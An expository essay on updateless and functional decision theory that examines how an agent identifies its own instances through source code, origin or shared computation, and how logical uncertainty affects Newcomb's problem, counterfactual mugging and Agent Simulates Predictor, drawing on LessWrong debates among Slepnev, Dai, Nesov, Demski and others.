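Slepnev once explained UDT by dividing it into two parts. "Simple UDT" starts from the possible histories of a decision problem and the location of every instance of the agent in them. This is the one-player game, and Slepnev thought simple UDT was the complete and correct solution for the problems it covers. "General UDT" starts from a description that does not identify the agent's instances, such as a huge program that computes a universe. The agent has to find its own instances in the description, which reduces the problem to one that simple UDT covers. Slepnev wrote that general UDT had many unsolved problems, most of them about logical uncertainty and reasoning with limited resources.

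Slepnev illustrated the general problem with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. A computer built inside the grid runs a program that controls robot arms, also made of cells. The program should move the arms so that the grid ends up in states that score well on some utility function. The initial state may contain several computers of different designs that all run this program. The program receives a complete description of that state, so it has no ordinary uncertainty. Causation doesn't help it much, because some automata can run backwards as well as forwards. He expected that anyone writing such a program would first give it a description of itself, so that it could find its own instances, and would then have it look for the logical consequences of its possible outputs.

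The same issue had come up in 2010 under AlephNeil's post. Vladimir Nesov at first read Dai's theory as simple UDT, in which the agent wouldn't notice another program with the same source code unless the problem statement pointed it out. AlephNeil wondered whether the agent would then two-box if the predictor ran a program T with the same code as S but a different name. Dai replied that he had never intended anyone to supply the agent's locations. In his world programs, S was the agent's actual source code, not a special symbol meaning "a copy of the agent". The agent was supposed to handle copies and predictions of itself implicitly, though Dai added that this had problems he did not know how to solve. Nesov then agreed that finding the points from which the agent controls the world is a task for the mathematical intuition subroutine.

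In another thread, Nesov argued against treating the world as a ready-made function from the agent's strategy to a payoff. He wrote that there are right and wrong ways to read an outcome as depending on a decision, and that knowing a right one exists does not help anyone find it. UDT was supposed to find this dependence, so someone who assumes it has already been found will see no reason for the theory.

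### What the labels assume

A labelled tree makes four assumptions, and a modeller can get each of them wrong separately.

One assumption is that there is a single player. In his 2014 post, signed cousin_it, Slepnev also applied the model to problems with several people. He put their decision nodes in sequence, grouped the nodes into information sets and solved the result as a one-player game. This works well for Dai's two copies, who get $10 if one goes left and the other right. The player has one information set for the number 1 and another for the number 2, and picks a different direction in each. If the second person were a stranger who also wanted the $10, the payoffs would be the same, but nobody could choose for both of them, so a one-player tree would be too optimistic.

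The assumption also covers a single person over time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski distinguishes an "agent-moment", an agent at the time of one decision, from an "agent-over-time", a collection of agent-moments that we group into one identity. Any game tree with two decision nodes for one player relies on such a grouping.

The modeller also assumes that certain nodes belong to the player. The simulation tree and the fixed-chance tree for Newcomb's problem describe the same events in the same order, but differ in whether the root belongs to the player or to chance.

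A modeller who puts the player's nodes into one information set also assumes that the agent won't use any difference in what it observes at those nodes. For example, if the predictor simulates the agent in a white room and the real room is grey, the two instances have different information, and a player could in principle one-box only in white rooms.

The last assumption is that nothing else varies with the player's choice. If the modeller has overlooked a second predictor, or an opponent who reasons the same way as the player, the game still has a definite solution, but it may be wrong.

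### A primitive "I", and source code in its place

One problem with the primitive "I" that Dai rejected in 2019 is that it carries no information about which other things in the world are connected with it. The agent could give the statement "I take one box" a probability and predict what its own hand will do, but it could not work out what the predictor's computer did yesterday. Somebody would have to add a rule for that, and the rule would identify the connections that the primitive was supposed to identify.

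Source code provides such a rule, because an agent that knows it runs program S can look for S in any description of the world. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, combined with their beliefs and utilities. A function can have many instantiations, and their outputs all change together in the hypothetical situations that an FDT agent considers.

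Leslie (1991) described a similar idea earlier, without programs. He imagined a universe with two halves, in which he has an exact double. If he throws a stone, so does his double, so if he wants to kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone suitably in his own. He called this "quasi-causing", and thought it was not true causation but just as good for getting things done. His argument depends on the other man really being his double, and source code is one way to make that condition precise.

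To use the rule, the agent needs its own code. Programmers can provide it by "quining" (named after the philosopher W. V. Quine). The program contains a template of its own text with one gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. Filling the gap produces the program's complete text, so it can refer to itself without containing an endless series of copies.

A participant in the 2010 discussion asked how an agent could check that the code it obtains this way is its own. If someone replaced the self-description with a description of a different program and left the rest of the agent alone, the result of a good check would change from "yes" to "no". The participant concluded that no agent can make such a check without an outside device that reads its code back to it.

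People cannot read their own code. Someone in the same discussion suggested identifying the agent by its experiences, so that "if I choose A" would mean "if everything with my experiences and memories chooses A". Someone replied that two people could have identical experiences and memories even though one has hidden software that makes him choose differently. Identifying agents by their experiences can therefore link agents whose choices are unrelated.

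In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead of supposing that its algorithm gives an output it doesn't give. This keeps "I" and avoids logical impossibilities, because the supposition is a contingent statement about who one is, and other possible agents do choose A. The proposal deals with Bensinger's worry, since the supposition contradicts nothing as long as the agent is not certain which kind it is. The agent still has to know how the contents of the box vary with the kind of agent it is, so its location in the world remains a separate problem.

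### How much must move with the choice

A version of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on identity. The predictor may run the agent's own program, a rewrite of that program by somebody else, or a statistical model of the agent's past behaviour. Let *w* be the probability that her model moves with the agent's choice, so that box B is full if the agent one-boxes and empty otherwise. With probability 1 − w the model does not move, and box B is full at a fixed rate r. The expected values are:

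- one-boxing: 1,000,000[w + (1 − w)r]
- two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − w)r + 1,000

The difference is 1,000,000w − 1,000, so one-boxing is better when w exceeds 0.001. The rate r makes no difference.

If r is 1/2, the predictor's accuracy is (1 + w)/2 for either choice. A w of 0.001 then gives an accuracy of 0.5005, the point at which one-boxing became better in the policy-dependent tree, and a w of 0.98 gives 99%. But accuracy alone does not determine w. A predictor who judges people by their records might be right about 99 people in 100 even though nothing anyone does today affects what she put in the box. Then w is 0, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

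For Parfit's hitchhiker, let r be the rate at which the driver stops when her judgement does not depend on his policy. Paying is better when

w(V − c) > (1 − w)rc

Here r matters, because a hitchhiker whom the driver would have rescued anyway gains nothing by paying. The threshold is highest at r = 1, where it is c/V, or 0.001 with the standard numbers. The story gives good reason to think w is far above this, since the driver reads this particular hitchhiker's face, which shows his intention. An ordinary probability can express this connection between face and intention.

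When the predictor runs a program, the tree still needs a value for w, but w may now be a probability about logic. If she runs the agent's own code on the same input, w is close to 1. If she runs a rewrite, the agent may have the full text of both programs and still not know whether they always give the same answer. No general method can settle this for every pair of programs. Suppose that after an hour of study the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the two match, and that if they don't, its choice has no effect on the predictor's program. One-boxing is then worth $49,000 more than two-boxing. With enough time the agent might learn that w should have been 0 or 1, but until then it is logically uncertain about which other program is, in effect, itself. Dai's 2019 answer to Leong applies here, even though the payoffs are those of the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

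Matching outputs would not be enough to make w equal to 1. A program that always returns "one-box" agrees with every agent that one-boxes, but it would still have returned "one-box" if the agent had taken both boxes. To estimate w, the agent has to ask what the predictor's program would have returned if S had returned something different, which again means supposing something contradictory about its own output.

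In the statistical model, w depends on where the tree begins and which past choices count as choices by the same player, and the modeller has to decide both. If the tree begins after the record is complete, today's choice cannot change the record, and w seems to be 0. But the same program may have produced the record. If it treats every Newcomb problem alike, a policy of one-boxing would also have led to a record of one-boxing, so w is high when measured from a root that comes before the record.

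### Is there a fact about which programs match?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill gives cases in which w seems to be 0 although the predictor is reliable. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Or she might have painted a box the agent's favourite colour. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm in either case, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

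A defender can accept the verdict, because if the prediction depends on nationality, taking both boxes does not change it and the agent has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Demski suggested this reply to MacAskill, who answered that the case for one-boxing had never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. The example with w supports the defender here. The two kinds of predictor can be equally accurate and still differ in what the agent would get by choosing otherwise, which seems a good reason to treat them differently.

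MacAskill also objects that FDT makes rational choice depend on tiny differences. A physical process that influences both a person's choice and the contents of the box could be changed step by step until it is a full predictor, and at some step FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Demski replied that every theory of expected utility switches at some point, for instance when one action's value rises from just below another's to just above it. This is a good answer if w rises gradually, since the two options are then almost equally good at the switch. It is less convincing if each process either runs the algorithm or doesn't, because w would then jump from 0 to 1 at one step, and the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000.

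MacAskill's most serious objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. The two compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same thing if people in the second calculator's country read an unmarked number as negative. MacAskill sees only two physical processes and a choice of interpretation. With enough freedom of interpretation, some part of the US economy might also count as running the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

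Demski accepts that a satisfactory account must rule out such interpretations, and that nobody has such an account yet. He thinks we also need one to answer other questions, such as which processes can suffer. He notes that FDT is well specified in some toy models, including one-player games. These models avoid MacAskill's objection because the modeller has already done the difficult part, which is choosing an interpretation.

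### Near copies

Exact copies are rare outside thought experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, mentions the idea that an agent fully controls exact copies of itself, and that its control over others drops sharply as they become less like it. Nobody has worked out how this would work.

In 2022 a LessWrong contributor called SMK argued that FDT does badly with near copies. The argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting yields 1 more. But an FDT agent playing against an exact twin compares the 3 it gets if their shared algorithm cooperates with the 1 it gets if the algorithm defects, so it cooperates.

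According to SMK, real agents can only approximate an ideal theory. One may estimate its expected utilities from random samples and another may use shortcuts for difficult planning problems, so the two are different programs. SMK's graph has arrows from the ideal theory to both approximations, but none between the approximations. An agent that intervenes on its own output therefore doesn't change its near twin's output, and it defects, while an agent that conditions on its own output treats it as evidence about the twin and cooperates if the two are similar enough.

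The example with w can be adapted to this game by letting the twin's choice match the agent's with probability w and otherwise letting the twin cooperate at a fixed rate. Cooperating is then better when w exceeds 1/3. In Newcomb's problem a chance of one in a thousand was enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Here the agent needs a much better reason to think that the other player's choice is correlated with its own. SMK considers whether the two agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation, but argues that this is too unlikely because there are so many possible approximations.

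SMK leaves it unclear whether the same argument makes FDT two-box. If the predictor simulates the FDT agent perfectly, the agent one-boxes. If the predictor is only a good psychologist who approximates the ideal theory in her own way, the agent may two-box. If she instead approximates the agent, her prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, and the agent should one-box.

One commenter thought SMK took the rules for drawing such graphs too seriously, since the graphs are practical models and different agents may have reasons to draw them differently. That is a fair point when a modeller decides that two approximations are close enough to share a node. But an agent that has to draw the graph itself still needs a standard for deciding when they are close enough.

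Nate Soares has a narrower idea of what has to match. In an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, he separated a whole person from the small part of the person that makes a given decision. He imagined a predictor, Omicron, that can easily tell whether you will one-box but has no idea what you would draw if you felt like drawing something. Similarly, two people who recognize the same simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, although neither controls the other. On this view, near copies can be exact copies in the part that makes the decision. SMK discusses a related reply, that agents may follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, but considers it fragile too. It also seems to work best for people who have already settled on a decision theory, since Soares notes that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem brings much more of their personality to the choice.

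### The same code in the wrong place

Identifying an agent by its source code looks too narrow when there are near copies, but *Identity and quining in UDT*, a LessWrong post by Squark, gives a case in which it looks too broad. In the post's "anti-Newcomb problem", Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is, and fills box B if that agent would one-box. A UDT player finds its own code in the simulation, treats the case as an ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A UDT agent that foresaw this and could rewrite itself would become a different kind of agent.

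Squark proposes that the agent define itself by its origin instead of its code. Every artificial agent has a "precursor", which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent. The agent would ask what would have happened if its precursor had built a successor with a different policy. Omega's simulation did not come from this precursor, so it stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. For the same two programs, w is 1 if code defines the agent and 0 if origin does.

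This solution does badly in one version of Newcomb's problem. Let XDT be the correct decision theory, whatever it is, and let Omega simulate an XDT agent. If XDT defines agents by origin, the XDT player and the simulation each take both boxes, so box B is empty and the player gets only $1,000. Squark accepted this result, arguing that the precursor cannot change what XDT recommends. Box B would therefore be empty whatever the precursor built, and a successor that one-boxed would get nothing. The commenter Manfred objected that an XDT agent that knew it faced this problem could choose to get the million. He and Squark agreed that the correct algorithm is the one a rational precursor should build, but disagreed about whether the precursor should treat XDT's answer as already fixed.

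Other readers suspected that the problem shows too little, since for any algorithm one can invent a world where it does badly. KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a proton beam that destroys any computer that starts to run the algorithm. Squark replied that the beam destroys the computer whatever the algorithm decides, whereas the anti-Newcomb payoffs depend only on the player's decision. Squark was assuming that the contents of the box do not depend on that decision, and so was already treating the simulated agent as someone other than the player.

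Identifying the agent by its origin doesn't remove logical uncertainty either. When a commenter worried that copies would stop cooperating, Squark answered that two agents with similar precursors would still cooperate, because one precursor's output determines the other's. The agent then has to judge whether two precursors match. Dai also pointed out that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what the precursor built. The successor would then have to suppose something it knows to be false in order to consider other policies.

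A related conflict appears in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*. Omega picks a program at random from a very large but finite collection and runs it as if it had been matched with itself. Box B is full if that program one-boxes. The player's program comes from the same collection and learns which program Omega picked. In a simplified version from the comments, the collection has two programs. Both take two boxes when Omega has picked the other one. When Omega has picked the player's own program, *b* takes one box and *c* takes both. Their average payoffs are:

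- b: ½ × 1,000,000 + ½ × 1,000 = 500,500
- c: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1,001,000 = 501,000

A programmer should therefore choose c. But once the program learns that Omega picked it, identity by source code favours one-boxing, because the code that filled the box is its own code. The programmer reasons differently because choosing b as the player doesn't add another one-boxer to the collection. As one reader complained, the collection in the original version is so large that the difference is far too small to matter in practice, but the principle is the same. Even when two programs are identical, one must still decide whether to imagine their shared output changing everywhere or a different program in the player's place.

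### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* traces such difficulties to a picture of the agent as something outside its environment. In its example, Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no such function to feed actions into, and her action is one more fact about the world. The world may also contain several things that are approximately Emmy.

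If the world of a decision problem already has an agent-shaped hole in it, it's easy to describe from the outside what a different agent would have achieved, by removing the first agent and putting in another. But making the hole is "most of the work". The survey makes the same criticism of game theory, which divides a world with several agents into the agents and everything else. The one-player game makes this division too, even when one of the player's nodes is inside the predictor.

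Demski has since tried to define what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. He starts with a "decision-point", which consists of an agent's beliefs at one moment and the actions available to it. An adviser considers a single decision-point. If the agent sees two full boxes, the best advice seems to be to take both. A designer considers a decision problem, which Demski defines as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of events. The function can call the procedure several times, for example once for the prediction and once for the real choice, but it has no access to the procedure's code. For the designer, the procedure that leaves the thousand in box A does better.

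Demski's definition also lets us ask whether a given agent could be in the problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a follower of CDT smokes. If it knows this about itself, it cannot consistently believe that its smoking is evidence of the lesion in the way the statistics suggest. Demski argues that we shouldn't criticize a theory for what it recommends in a problem its followers could never be in. But someone still has to write the function and decide where the agent's choices enter it, so the definition makes the designer's standpoint explicit but doesn't give an agent a way to locate itself.

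He hopes to get closer to Emmy's situation by looking at agents in nature. An animal's heart, teeth and search for food serve a common purpose, and good advice to one part should not set it against the others. Decision-points might then belong to one agent when they share a purpose. This would give some content to the assumption that there is a single player, but it would not be enough to identify which nodes are the player's, because two strangers can share a purpose without either one's choice determining the other's.

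None of this makes the one-player game illegitimate, since every formal model takes something as given. Textbook decision theory starts with a list of acts and states, and Bayesian theories start with a prior whose origin they don't explain. Demski suggests that judgements about what would follow from a different output may be subjective in the way a prior may be, though he admits that leaving more things open is worse.

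A modeller may also know exactly what the labels should be. Developers who test an AI agent in a simulation know that it runs the same program as the real agent, because they copied it. Squark similarly argues that a programmer who installs an AI in a robot knows where the AI is, and has little reason to let it mistake itself for something else that happens to share its code. In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the storyteller can likewise stipulate that the prediction follows the agent's policy. But the programmer can label only the predictors he foresees. If the robot later meets one that runs an unfamiliar program, it will have to estimate w for itself.

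## Problems that the game cannot state without logical uncertainty

A robot that has to estimate whether an unfamiliar program matches its own is uncertain about a mathematical fact. In some decision problems, the payoffs depend on such a fact even when it is clear which parts of the world are the agent. The effect on the one-player game is easiest to see when a calculation replaces the coin in a problem that the game solves.

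### Counterfactual mugging with a fair coin

Counterfactual mugging, Dai's first example, comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Nesov's version, Omega, who never lies, asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Dai swaps heads and tails. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so it could not commit in advance, and it will never meet Omega again.

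If Omega predicts by simulation, the tree is:

```
coin
├─ tails (1/2)
│    player is asked for $100
│    ├─ pay             -100
│    └─ refuse             0
└─ heads (1/2)
     player is asked for $100 (in Omega's simulation)
     ├─ pay           10,000
     └─ refuse             0
```

Omega tells the simulated player that the coin fell tails, so both decision nodes are in one information set. If the player pays with probability *p* at each node, the expected payoff is

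EU(p) = ½(−100p) + ½(10,000p) = 4,950p

The best policy is to pay with probability 1, which is worth $4,950. Each path contains only one decision node, so it makes no difference whether the player's random draws are independent. The only uncertainty is about a coin, and a probability of 1/2 is enough to describe it.

Many people find paying harder to accept here than in Parfit's hitchhiker, because an agent that pays after tails gets nothing in return. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) calls such cases "mixed-upside". The gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which the agent no longer believes in when it decides, and the size of the gain depends on the prior. In "all-upside" cases, the updateless choice is better for the agent in the situation it is actually in.

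A commenter on Nesov's post showed how much the prior matters by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − r) and refusing is worth 10,000r, so paying is better if r is below about 0.33. The agent's prior therefore needs careful thought, but the game can represent No-mega with one more chance node.

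### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Omega could instead use the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it had been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each case a probability of one half, and the arithmetic looks the same as before.

However, one of the two branches is now logically impossible. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent always checks the digit before it pays. Omega then has to predict what the agent would do after correctly calculating that an odd digit is even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that this question has no definite answer. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, but one may have a much shorter proof, and another participant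 suggested that Omega could go by that one. This works badly if the digit's parity has a very short proof, since the agent may then be unable to arrange an even shorter proof that it pays. A defender of the idea answered that a logical fact may be usable as a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

The prior is also harder to justify. The agent's ignorance of the digit may support even odds, but the odds should also reflect how Omega chose the question. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant imagined an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers the prize if they are true. The agent should refuse this offer even if it cannot tell whether the statement is true. Demski made the related point that giving up $10 for $1 million in a world that the agent's own prior makes incredibly unlikely is a bad deal, even if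 Omega considers that world likely.

Another difference is that the agent may be able to calculate the digit before it answers. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that it may have to pay even then. An AI that cannot yet calculate the digit must write a program that will meet Omega and will have all the computing power it needs. The AI receives whatever the program wins or loses. Its only real decision is whether the program should pay, which amounts to a bet that loses $100 if the digit is even and wins $10,000 if it is odd. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it should take the bet. It should therefore write a program that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even, although the request then seems no more reasonable than a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

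If the AI would itself refuse in that position, it would want a successor that reasons differently. Decision theorists call an agent reflectively consistent if it does not want this. To be reflectively consistent here, the agent apparently needs a prior over mathematical statements that it never revises, whatever it later proves. The post calls this "a very tall order".

One participant, who leaned towards not paying, explained why logical facts might deserve different treatment. A UDT agent usually works with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation only tells it where in the collection it is. A calculation can reveal something about the worlds themselves, which changes the value of every strategy. Someone else thought the two kinds of uncertainty were interchangeable, and imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until you solve the problem,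 you are ignorant of the answer and of the contents of the safe in the same way. That seems right about ignorance, but only the contents could have been different, so the example doesn't help Omega say what would have happened with a different digit.

### Drawing the tree anyway

In his 2014 post on one-player games, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, said that paying was probably right in the logical version too, but that his model lacked the detail to show it. The commenter lackofcheese then drew a tree that began with a 50/50 "logical prior" over the two values of the digit and gave the player an option to calculate. The optimal policy in this tree was to pay Omega, even after calculating.

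Slepnev agreed that the diagram gave the right answer, but objected that lackofcheese had not explained what a logical prior was. One of the two worlds is inconsistent, and Slepnev asked how we know that calculating the digit by another method there would give the same result "rather than blow up the calculator or something". He thought a precise definition would make the problem look more like programs or logical formulas than like a diagram. lackofcheese conceded that the prior was a relatively big assumption, but saw no good reason for any split other than 50/50.

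lackofcheese also thought of a way to beat Omega. The agent could run a separate proof engine that derives as many consequences as possible from the supposed value of the digit. If the engine reaches a contradiction, the agent is in the impossible branch, so it pays and Omega counts it as a payer. Otherwise it refuses. If this worked, the agent would win $10,000 when the digit was odd and keep its $100 when it was even. The two decision nodes would then no longer belong to one information set. By putting them in one set, lackofcheese's tree assumes that the agent's reasoning cannot tell a possible world from an impossible one.

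In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev found another gap when he wrote the problem as a program. His agent searches only short proofs. Omega searches medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof can settle the logical coin. If the coin favours the agent, Omega pays if there is a medium-length proof of the statement "if the coin has gone against the agent, the agent pays". The agent finds a short proof that paying yields −100 in one case and 10,000 in the other. It finds no proof of a better result for refusing, so it pays.

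But the agent cannot prove that refusing yields nothing. For all it knows, there is a medium-length proof that the coin has gone in its favour. The first half of Omega's statement would then be false, so Omega could prove the statement about any agent, and refusers would get the $10,000 too. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium-length proof settles the coin, which it cannot do with short proofs. Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to compute. It therefore can't work out all its counterfactuals, and pays only because it cannot tell what would happen if it refused. This difficulty doesn't arise in a tree, because whoever draws it writes 0 at the end of the branch for refusing.

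Demski replied that an agent could guess that the coin was hard, either from experience or from the kind of assumption cryptography relies on. Slepnev granted that an agent using logical induction might quickly become confident of this. Slepnev's objection is therefore strong against agents that accept only proofs but much weaker against agents with reasonable degrees of belief. This difference is an argument for using logical probabilities here.

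### An agent that can predict its predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher described it, and Slepnev wrote it up in 2011. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out what is in box B. Once it knows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can reason that the agent will simulate it, treat the prediction as settled and take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, and would have done better if it had been unable to work out the prediction.

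*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) proves this for a pair of programs. The predictor searches proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound. It fills box B only if it first finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches proofs in PA, with enough time to trace everything the predictor does. It looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it succeeds. The argument runs as follows:

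1. If the predictor fills box B, PA can verify this by tracing the predictor's program. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. If the predictor leaves box B empty, PA can verify this too. The best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it again takes both.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds it, concludes that the agent takes both boxes and leaves box B empty.

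The result changes if the two programs swap proof systems. An agent that uses ZFC can prove that the predictor's PA proofs are trustworthy, so it proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. A commenter on the post pointed out that in the first case PA cannot prove that the predictor's system is even consistent, so the agent arguably has no reason to trust the prediction and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing without also proving that it pays $1,000,000. The agent proves only the first of these because it has already computed the prediction and holds it fixed.

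Nesov once dismissed the problem, arguing that such a predictor is no better than a rock because its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Dai answered many years later that the predictor does respond to the agent, because it reasons about the kind of agent it faces and would have made a different prediction for a different agent.

A reader suggested that the agent could simply decide not to run the predictor's program. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that does so by itself, and that the existing formalizations of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". He had some success with a simpler problem in which the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can take one box if N is very large and has a short definition. The agent fails if N is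 a large random number, because a proof about the world program has to quote N and is therefore longer than the logarithm of N. An exhaustive search for a proof of that length takes more than N steps, so the simulation ends before the agent finds the proof it needs.

Slepnev said that his game model could not capture Agent Simulates Predictor at all, "because logical uncertainty is the whole point". lackofcheese tried anyway. In his tree the player has two information sets, one for each prediction it might discover, and therefore four deterministic policies:

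| Policy | Chance that the predictor expects one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Always take both | 0 | 1,000 |
| Do what was predicted | x | 1,000 + 999,000x |
| Do the opposite | y | 1,001,000y |

The story does not determine x or y. If the agent does whatever the predictor expects, either prediction would come true, and if it does the opposite, neither would. lackofcheese guessed that the usual reading makes both numbers 0. The missing values hardly matter, because always taking one box is the best policy unless y exceeds about 0.999. lackofcheese concluded that being able to simulate the predictor was no different from having transparent boxes. Slepnev still thought that logical uncertainty "has to be tackled head on", but he suggested restating the problem so that the predictor considers only what the agent does on seeing both boxes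 full, as in Drescher's transparent boxes.

The tree gives the right advice, but it assumes that the player chooses a policy before observing the result of the simulation. The proof-searching agent has no such earlier stage, because it uses the same proofs to find both the prediction and the outcome of each action. The tree also assumes that the predictor, with its limited resources, can recognize an agent that always takes one box.

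*Two Types of Updatelessness* classifies this as an all-upside case because one-boxers do better in the situation they are actually in. The argument for ignoring a calculation is stronger here than in logical counterfactual mugging, where an agent that pays ends up $100 worse off in its actual situation.

### Programs that are not copies

The same problem arises between two agents whose programs are similar but not identical. Dai imagined a prisoner's dilemma in which one such agent moves first and the other sees the move before replying. UDT can handle this, because the second agent doesn't update on what it sees and can still treat the two choices as linked. But suppose the second agent has enough computing power to calculate the first one's move. Once it has calculated the move with certainty, its own choice is no longer evidence about the other's, so it defects. The first agent foresees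 this and also defects, so with the payoffs used earlier they get 1 each instead of 3.

In Dai's formulation, the agent cannot choose to avoid the calculation, because the mathematical intuition subroutine determines what to calculate and the agent does not optimize that subroutine. Dai thought UDT lacked a theory of logical uncertainty that would specify how different agents, or computations in general, are correlated. Nesov preferred to look for a logical theory of how processes interact and thought that talk of uncertainty obscured the question. Dai saw asking how two programs are correlated as the same kind of question as asking how probable it is that P differs from NP.

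A one-player tree treats the two agents' choices as one policy and therefore as fully dependent, while an ordinary two-player game treats them as independent. Partial dependence, as between near copies, requires a number like w in the previous section. If both programs can be read, that number is a probability assigned to a logical claim.

Slepnev's one-player game covers situations with a single agent and no logical uncertainty. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that UDT itself makes real sense only in these situations.

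A UDT agent wants to choose its policy before it learns anything, including what the other agents will do. This is an advantage against an opponent who learns the agent's policy and responds to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A UDT driver can adopt the policy of never swerving, and an opponent who knows this has to swerve. But two UDT drivers may both adopt that policy and crash. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He thinks that agents normally learn which outcome to coordinate on from experience, real or imagined, and that UDT rules out this sort of learning. An agent behind a veil of ignorance can coordinate with itself because it has one prior, but it has no reason to assume that other agents, behind their own veils, started from the same prior.

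Slepnev replied that no player is best against all opponents, so a theory could hardly be expected to solve every multiplayer game. UDT solves part of the problem, and he wanted simple, precise examples that would help extend it. This seems a fair defence of UDT as a theory for one agent, but it does not help an agent that needs to know how closely its choice is tied to somebody else's.

### How much to forget

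Logical counterfactual mugging and Agent Simulates Predictor both suggest that an agent should sometimes be updateless about logic as well as about observations. It would then choose a policy from the state it was in before doing certain calculations. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of a way to do this as one of the main problems for agents that use logical induction.

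Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a simple method in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its probabilities to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how to act on the results. In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent eventually learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute during the short run. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it takes one box if the predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent chose. If the predictor fills box B whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which raises its average payoff to nearly $1,000,050.

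Choosing the length of the short run is difficult. If it is too long, the inductor may compute the fact that the agent was supposed to ignore, but a run that is too short leaves the agent to commit itself based on nearly worthless beliefs, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about its early probabilities. Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Many quick tests give evidence about whether the number is prime, and nothing determines how many the agent should apply before it chooses. He called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on this.

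A contributor to a later discussion argued instead that an agent should be updateless about observations but update on everything it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, on this view, and could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems likely to occur in practice. It pays Parfit's driver, and it pays Omega after a physical coin toss. It refuses to pay in logical counterfactual mugging once it knows the digit, and it gets only $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor if it calculates the prediction. The contributor accepted such losses, reasoning that logical muggings are probably rare and that an agent can sometimes commit itself by other means, such as building another agent.

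Critics of this view doubt that anyone can separate observations from computations. An agent that reads a digit of pi from a calculator has made an observation, but it has learned the same thing as if it had calculated the digit itself. They also point out that commitments don't remove the problem, because an agent that commits early has to do so before it has thought much. And situations like logical counterfactual mugging could arise in bargaining, where an agent that updates on its calculations about an opponent may give in to one that has decided not to.

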